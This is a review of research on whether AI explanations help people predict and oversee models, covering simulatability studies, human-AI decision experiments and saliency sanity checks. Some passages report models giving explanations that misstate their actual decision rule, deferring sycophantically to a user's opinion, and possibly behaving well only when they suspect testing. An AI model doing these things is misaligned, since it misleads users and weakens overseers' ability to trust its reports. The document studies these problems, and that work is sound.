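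A vivid detail could also mislead people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this case to show how people can abandon a correct prediction because of a detail that sounds relevant but does not determine the model's answer. Nothing on the screen shows people which details are criteria that the model will apply again.

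People are also too confident when they judge whether a language model's answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures this with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence in a set of answers and the share that are correct. If a person is 90% sure of a set of answers and 60% of them are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. People who read the models' standard explanations had a much larger calibration error than the models' own confidence scores did. On multiple-choice questions, people's error came mainly from overconfidence.

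### When other models make the predictions

Recruiting people is slow, so many researchers now use a language model as the observer. Hong and Roth tested both people and AI judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 0.30 and of a stronger one by about 0.15, compared with 0.02 for people. On the questions that people had also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a person.

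They can still show whether an explanation contains useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested self-explanations from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes/no questions based on tables, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The similar cases mostly came from the same real datasets and differed from the first in at most two features. For example, one patient might be 45 and the other 65, with otherwise identical results.

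If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the simulatability gain is $A_1 - A_0$. An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain only 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a normalised gain of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalised gain from 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth's human volunteers, on different questions, had a normalised gain of about 5%.

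These averages include some bad failures. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again. The normalised gain on moral dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes cases, and explanations from the Gemma 3 models made predictions about moral dilemmas worse.

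An explanation can produce a positive gain without drawing on self-knowledge. One that mentions age and chest pain would help an observer predict many models, whichever model wrote it. To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across five families. They take the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But about nine-tenths or more of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it came from reasons that another model could supply.

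### Odd behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, chose harder material. They built a program called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model and tests what caused it:

1. CHIVE runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator, itself a language model, reads the responses and picks out something unexpected.
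3. The investigator edits the prompt in different ways and collects 30 fresh responses to each version, to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the proposed cause.

One prompt contained an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names evidently influenced its answers more than the arithmetic did. When the investigator changed only the names, to "a" and "b", just 1 response in 30 was wrong. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Even with a code comment that explained each parameter, it was 73%.

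Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of these experiments into a prediction test. An AI predictor read the conversation and a claim, for example that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The scores below are for claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a true claim as more likely than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

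| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when the predictors could consult the tools more often.

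The tools' output usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions included the link for only three of them.

A predictor that had to guess the link could get it wrong. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity. It lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

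The same kinds of tools have done well in audits where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and an AI auditor tries to discover it. The secret word shows up in the activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so the auditor can search for whatever doesn't belong. When a parameter name confuses a model, the cause is already in the prompt and nothing looks out of place. Success in these audits is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour.

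The negative result has limits too. Karvonen and colleagues tested questions that anyone could answer by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, without needing to predict the outcome. They use these as a stand-in for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Tools that fail on the first kind of question may still help with the second, though the failure is a reason to doubt it. The main test also included only behaviours with a fairly clear cause, although dropping that filter did not change the result. Finally, the predictors could read activations but could not alter them or trace the connections inside the network, which might reveal the link they missed.

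### Training models to be predictable

If explanations often leave out what an observer needs, developers could train models to include it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one version, they planted a cue in the question, such as a professor's opinion, and the simulator had to predict the model's answer without the cue. When the reasoning misled the simulator, the model rewrote it, and the researchers trained on the rewrite if the simulator then predicted correctly.

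This worked well for planted cues. On one set of logic problems, the simulator caught 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts report an overall improvement of 35 points on a score that combines catches and false alarms.

In one example, a user described eating a spouse's last donut and suggested it was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons about etiquette. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. It still deferred to the user, as the training allowed, but an observer could now see that it was deferring.

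For changed questions without a planted cue, the improvement was about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on one kind of question did not carry over to the other. Training also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. The model had learned to report a particular kind of influence, which is useful to a monitor that checks for it. The simulators in these experiments were all language models, so nobody knows how much the new reasoning would help a person.

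### Why the results differ

Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped AI observers, but Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit when they gave five AI observers ordinary self-explanations of the behaviours CHIVE had discovered. The results probably differ because the questions did. If a model's explanation is that a patient's age raises the risk of heart disease, that reason applies to many similar patients, and the test covers those patients. A model that misreads a function because of its parameter names has no such rule to give, and may not detect its mistake.

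Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain these behaviours. The new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. They helped weak observers but misled strong ones, which could already predict well from the conversation alone.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' observers expected the model's answer to change too often. One of them, Qwen3-32B, predicted a different answer in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting the observer's bias. Many of Hong and Roth's volunteers had the opposite bias and assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer, so an explanation suggesting that the answer will stay the same would help them less. Stronger AI observers also gained less from explanations, about 5 points compared with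 11 or 12 for weaker ones.

Researchers also haven't settled whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effect of prompt edits, each on equal amounts of data about itself and about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but the two results are compatible because Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations without training, while Karvonen and colleagues tested yes/no predictions after training. Still, the Karvonen result gives no reason to trust a model's explanation of its own behaviour more than another model's explanation of it.

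The human evidence on self-explanations is much more limited because it comes from 28 volunteers and GPT-4, a model from 2023. An obvious next experiment is to give people the patient records and explanations that helped Mayne and colleagues' AI observers. If people's predictions improved as much as the AI observers' did, the weak result with GPT-4 would seem to be due to the trivia questions used. If people only became more confident, we could infer little about human understanding from the AI observers' gains.

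## Do people and models decide better together when the model explains itself?

A doctor who can predict a diagnostic model's output still has to decide whether to act on it. Experiments on joint decisions therefore compare the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. If the pair is more accurate than the person but not the model, the model has helped the person, but the model alone would have been at least as accurate. Complementary performance means that the pair is more accurate than either the person or the model alone.

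### A quiz game with a computer teammate

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, measured explanations by how much they improved people's play in Quizbowl, a trivia game. A question appears one word at a time, with the hardest clues first, and players can buzz in to answer at any point. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so a good player buzzes early without guessing recklessly.

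The computer teammate was a search engine. It compared the words shown so far with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, found the closest match and offered that document's subject as its answer. The screen could show three kinds of help:

- guesses, a list of the ten best answers with their scores
- evidence, which consisted of extracts from the documents behind the top guess
- highlights on the words that the question and those documents had in common

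Each of the three kinds of help could be on or off, which made eight displays. The display changed at random from question to question.

Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts recruited through a Quizbowl forum and 600 answers from 30 novices hired online. They used a regression to separate the effect of each display from the player's skill and the question's difficulty. Highlights were the most useful single aid for experts, and evidence was the most useful for novices. Experts gained more from seeing both at once, but novices did not, possibly because they had too much to read while the question was still running.

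Without help, novices buzzed much later than experts. With help, novices buzzed at about the same point as experts but were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much. Experts knew enough to dismiss bad suggestions, which fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people must add their own knowledge. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the experts played against one another and the novices played alone.

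One question asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War. The evidence on the screen was a passage about Thoreau doing this, and three experts who saw it answered "Civil Disobedience" before half of the question had appeared. No expert without the passage gave that answer before 72% of the question had appeared.

The other question described a book with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled "Ad Lectorem". The computer correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence was a sentence saying that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", which supports the guess because Osiander wrote it. Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers, which Feng and Boyd-Graber blame on the confusing "not".

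Unfaithful explanations, such as a surrogate that misdescribes the model, can't be the cause of the failures here. The search engine used a linear scoring rule, and the highlights came from its own word matching. They correctly marked "preface" and "Ad Lectorem" as the words that had led it to Copernicus. But the players needed to know whether the matching sentence supported the answer, and even a faithful list of shared words doesn't settle that. Faithfulness wasn't enough here, though it may still help, since the study included no unfaithful highlights for comparison.

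### Learning where a model fails

The novices would have done better if they had known which kinds of question the computer got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Someone who knows the boundary can accept the model's output when it is likely to be right and override it otherwise. The paper argues that people learn the boundary more easily when a few features are enough to describe it and when the model fails consistently beyond it.

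Suppose a model that classifies film reviews mislabels every review containing "never". A regular user would soon notice. If the model mislabels only a third of those reviews, with no obvious pattern, the user needs many more examples to notice the tendency, and even then will often guess wrong about whether the model has mislabeled the next one.

A highlight describes one output, so it doesn't show which kinds of input the model gets wrong. Users have to work that out from past mistakes or from a cue that tends to accompany mistakes, such as low confidence.

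### An evenly matched model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that had found benefits from explanations, the models were much more accurate than the participants. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the model would therefore have raised their scores. In every case, the model alone would have done better than the person and model together.

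They therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people did each task under each condition. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. People who had the model's help always saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually LIME highlights, and for logic questions it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book.

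On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the model alone. People working with the model also did better than either alone on the other two tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 88% when the model also highlighted text supporting its predicted label.

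On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, leaving the average flat. On book reviews, however, the highlights helped people catch the model's mistakes. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the model less.

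To test how much high-quality highlights could help, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand. More participants found the model's help useful with these highlights than with confidence alone (70% compared with 57% on beer reviews), but their decisions were no better.

Participants also described how they had used the model. Of the 409 usable descriptions, 138 mentioned the explanations. Only 17 mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning, and 29 mentioned using them to read faster. Another 90 mentioned the confidence score. About a quarter of those participants used the score alone as a crude error boundary and stopped trusting the model when the score fell below a threshold, often one above 80%.

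### One hundred cases

An explanation can change people's behaviour without changing their accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes/no cases. A person gets a case right either by accepting the model's advice when it is right or by rejecting it when it is wrong, which leaves only the correct answer.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 72 + 8 = 80 |
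| 94% | 76% | 75.2 + 4.8 = 80 |
| 94% | 40% | 75.2 + 12 = 87.2 |

Suppose the first row describes people who see no explanation. An explanation that makes the model more persuasive in general might move them to the second row, where they accept much more of the wrong advice. But because the model is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20, accepting slightly more of the right advice makes up for this. In the third row, by contrast, the explanation has made right advice more convincing and wrong advice less convincing.

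In general, if the model's accuracy is $p$ and people accept a share $a$ of its right advice and $b$ of its wrong advice, their accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

This is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is the rate at which people reject wrong advice divided by the rate at which they reject right advice. With a model that is right 80% of the time, this ratio has to exceed 4. The ratio is exactly 4 in the first two rows and 10 in the third. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it has to exceed 19. So as models improve, people have to be much more selective about when they overrule them, or they will make the result worse.

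When a question has more than two possible answers, a person who spots bad advice still has to find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people labelling images with a model that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and 82% accurate with the model, while Blake is 50% accurate alone and 55% accurate with it. They rely on the model equally well, but Blake still mislabels half of the images that the model gets wrong.

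Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. If a model is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, an unsure person should accept the model's advice, even in a case where it proves wrong. They would instead judge reliance by whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. By that standard, some of what experiments count as over-reliance is sensible. The combined accuracy of the person and model is still a fair test under either standard.

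### Hundreds of experiments

The pattern in Bansal and colleagues' study may have been specific to reviews and logic puzzles. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* To put measures such as accuracy and error on one scale, they converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

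Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Pairs did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's results on two tasks. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The suggested reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. By the inequality above, for the pair to beat the AI on the hotel reviews, people would have had to reject its wrong advice about 2.7 times as often as its right advice, and they weren't that selective.

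Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide up a task. This suggestion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the experiments being compared differed in many other ways. The comparison also treats all explanations alike, so it could miss a benefit that only some kinds provide. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations does depend on such differences, but they had too few studies to detect this.

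Most of those experiments predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI and used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 the analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the pair again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

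This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ in other respects, and they report no such association for gains over the better of the person or the model alone. Explanations could produce this pattern just by persuading people to accept more advice, whether right or wrong. In the 100-case example, people who accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice get 66 cases correct. If an explanation raises both figures by 20 points, they get 78, still fewer than the model's 80. They gain 12 cases without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

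### Explanations that people barely read

An explanation can't help people tell good advice from bad if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

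To test whether people read the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of them. Of the people who received it, 87% missed it. That figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations, because the case was easy and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. People did look longer when they had a reason to, taking about twice as long over their final choice when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed.

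When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They had some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but not much. Their final accuracy was 72.3%, up from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion and about the same as the AI's 73%.

Text was the most persuasive format for people with no experience of AI. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so its correctness made little difference. People with experience switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. These subgroup figures are descriptive, and Spillner and colleagues found the pattern while looking for reasons their original study had gone wrong, so it needs a new test.

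### Knowing how a writing assistant works

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether people supervise a model better if they learn how it works before they start, instead of reading an explanation with every output. The 48 participants had little experience of AI writing tools. Each wrote a job cover letter with an assistant that suggested up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers deliberately put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

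Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions, how the program filters them and how the writer's text affects them. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the first video taught a functional model and the second added a structural one. Participants who watched the longer video scored higher on questions about the mechanism.

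These participants wrote letters with more errors per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and accepted more faulty suggestions per word. They also rated the assistant as easier to use, although that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning about the mechanism may have made the assistant seem more competent.

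A simpler explanation for why the video didn't help is that it taught viewers a structural model of the assistant but nothing about its error boundary. Knowing that a language model proposes likely continuations doesn't help anyone spot which of the five on the screen has a misspelt word. This explanation accounts for the lack of a benefit, but not the apparent harm.

The harm may not be real. The two groups did not differ in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in the overall quality of their letters. Only 42% of those who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, though a check found no sign that this explained the accepted errors. A pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted after the longer video and 22% after the shorter one. The study is better evidence that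 structural knowledge doesn't guarantee good supervision than that it makes supervision worse.

### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a model predicts only that there is a way through, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Solutions to many problems in computer science are likewise slow to find but quick to check.

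A check can sometimes confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the model's path through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be another route, so the person has to solve that maze unaided. But they save time on all the others, which can make the pair better than either alone, even if the model is weaker than the person.

Whether an explanation settles a question doesn't depend on its format. If a trusted encyclopedia says Einstein was born in Ulm, highlighting that sentence settles where he was born. But a reviewer who praises a film's special effects may go on to call the film terrible, so highlighting the praise doesn't settle whether the review is positive.

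Faithfulness matters little for checking an answer. The drawn path would be just as useful if the model had found its answer some other way and added the path afterwards. A complete list of a large linear model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a model's abilities over time and are useful for finding its faults.

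They list 29 results from earlier experiments as evidence. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let the person verify the model's answer. In 21 of those, the person and model together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did do better, but apparently would have done so without the explanation. In the remaining five results, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair did better than either alone. These five include the maze task and several kinds of question answering.

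The split is less clear than it looks, partly because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. One of the five successes is the Quizbowl study, which Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed as a failure. They pointed out that Feng and Boyd-Graber never reported the computer's accuracy on the questions people played, and that the system could defeat top players. Without that accuracy figure, we can't tell whether the pairs beat the computer alone. The Thoreau passage is still a good example of an explanation that people could check, but the study isn't a clear case of complementary performance.

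The larger difficulty is that many important decisions can't be checked quickly. People can't use an explanation to verify that a defendant will be arrested again, because it hasn't happened yet. At best, an explanation can help them spot an obvious fault, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Even that is of limited use, because wrong predictions often have plausible reasons behind them and correct ones are sometimes based on bad reasons.

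### Making people think first

People also have to bother to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see the mistake.

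Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions. They had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. A comparison group had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forced to think |
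|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance on the AI but didn't make them more accurate overall. They rejected more of its bad advice but, it seems, also a little more of its good advice. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and the averages imply that people's accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. Both groups remained well below the 75% that the AI would have scored alone. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with no help did best.

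The designs had other drawbacks. People found them more complex than the plain explanation, and the more a person liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The designs also mainly helped people who reported on a short questionnaire that they enjoy effortful thinking. When participants had to choose both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement, only this group improved significantly on the meals that the AI got wrong.

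Making people commit to an answer first may lead them to hold on to their mistakes. Everyone in Spillner and colleagues' study answered first, and the longer they had spent on that answer, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed. This reluctance also protects people who were right to begin with.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

All these designs give people an answer to accept or reject. In 2023, Miller proposed that a system should instead present evidence for and against each option and let the person decide, an approach he called evaluative AI. A doctor weighing three diagnoses would see which findings support or count against each one, but not which diagnosis the model ranks first. Fok and Weld expect this approach to keep people from fixating on the first answer they see, but also to take more time and effort.

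Fok and Weld also give a reason to think explanations could make answers easier to check. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. If the model names an exit and draws the path to it, the person can see that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. If the model draws the shortest path to each exit, the person can compare them. Fok and Weld predict complementary performance only in the second case, but they did not test this experimentally.

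Bansal and colleagues tested a partly similar approach. One of their displays showed the model's recommendation and highlighted the best evidence for both the positive and negative labels. Another did this only when the model's confidence was below its median, and otherwise explained just the predicted label. When the model was unsure, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often, as the designers had hoped, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the model helped only if people could then work out the answer themselves. They also had to catch the mistakes the model made with high confidence, and the second display gave no counter-evidence for those.

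This was not a full test of Miller's proposal, because the recommendation stayed on the screen. Removing the recommendation would prevent people from copying the model, but it would also take away help they often need. In the same experiments, the model's answer and a confidence score were enough to raise accuracy on beer reviews from 82% to 89%. A display of evidence alone would have to match that before it could replace a recommendation, and it would probably take people longer to use.

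## How does a simplified explanation get mistaken for the model's actual computation?

People who weigh the evidence behind a model's answer, instead of copying the answer, still depend on an explanation that leaves out most of the computation. What it leaves out can mislead them even when the model is tiny and the explanation is accurate.

Take three classifiers that check a film review for only two words, "moving" and "funny". All three output 0 if the review contains neither word and 1 if it contains both. They differ only when one of the words appears alone:

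| Rule | Neither word | One word | Both words | SHAP value of each word when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

SHAP averages each word's effect over the two possible orders. The AND classifier's output stays at 0 after the first word and rises to 1 after the second, so each word adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other. With the OR classifier, whichever word comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. The average is 0.5 in both cases. In general, if one word alone produces an output of $c$, the SHAP value of each word is

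$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The $c$ cancels out, so the highlight contains no information about it. But $c$ is the output if someone deletes one of the words: 0.5 for the average, 0 for AND and 1 for OR. A reader who sees two equally coloured words cannot tell which of these outputs to expect.

The SHAP values are correct, but they discard the interaction between the words. The interaction is the output for both words, minus the output for each word alone, plus the output for neither. Here it equals $1 - 2c$, which is 0 for the average, 1 for AND and −1 for OR. A display could add this as a third number, but a 20-word review has 190 pairs of words, as well as larger groups that may interact, so any display that people can read has to leave something out.

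An explanation can give a reader a false picture of the computation in three ways:

- **The explanation is unfaithful.** A display might give "moving" 0.9 and "funny" 0.1, although all three classifiers treat the words alike.
- **The explanation is faithful but partial, and the reader fills in the rest.** Someone sees 0.5 and 0.5 and assumes that the model takes an average.
- **The explanation holds for one case, and the reader generalises it.** In a review that contains only "moving", the word's SHAP value is 1 for the OR classifier and 0 for the AND classifier, so "moving" is not always worth half.

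A more faithful method would prevent only the errors that come from an unfaithful explanation.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

One way to catch an unfaithful explanation is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on image classifiers. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until all were random. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network, which could memorise the wrong labels but could not learn what a correctly labelled image looks like. A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

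Many saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation also calculates the gradient but discards negative values along the way, which makes the maps look cleaner. Its maps hardly changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird", so someone judging the map by eye would have no reason to doubt it.

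Another method, integrated gradients, multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the bird's outline remained visible after several layers were randomized. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A map showing only the strength of each pixel's attribution would have hidden that change.

Later studies narrowed these conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a single handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A trained network and a random one might both respond to it, in which case accurate maps of the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only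 one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and that leaving out the signs may have skewed some of the original results. The second point is only partly fair, because Adebayo and colleagues also reported comparisons that kept the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports their broader finding. In its image tests, every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

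The test's basic logic has survived these criticisms. A map that stays the same when it should differ cannot help anyone find faults in the model. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the two checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the user's task. For example, SHAP values for the AND classifier would change if somebody scrambled the classifier, but they would not reveal that it uses AND.

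### Filling in the missing rule

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, examined what readers add to an accurate explanation. To rule out errors in the explanations themselves, the study used two models simple enough to explain exactly. These were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and a decision tree. Both used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease.

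Each of the 200 British participants saw four kinds of explanation. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements. For example, a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance showed whether glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of each measurement's effect.

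| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Plot of the prediction as two measurements vary | 85% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| A small change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. They did best with the small change to the input, where 39% correctly answered that they could not infer whether the statement was true, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. They scored significantly lower with the other explanations. People who understood more of what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what was missing. With the bar chart and the model itself, those who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

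Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. That conclusion rests on only four explanations, each with its own statements, so differences in wording may account for some of the result. People may also dislike answering "cannot infer" in a quiz. Participants chose it fewer than two times on average, although it was the right answer for four of the eight statements.

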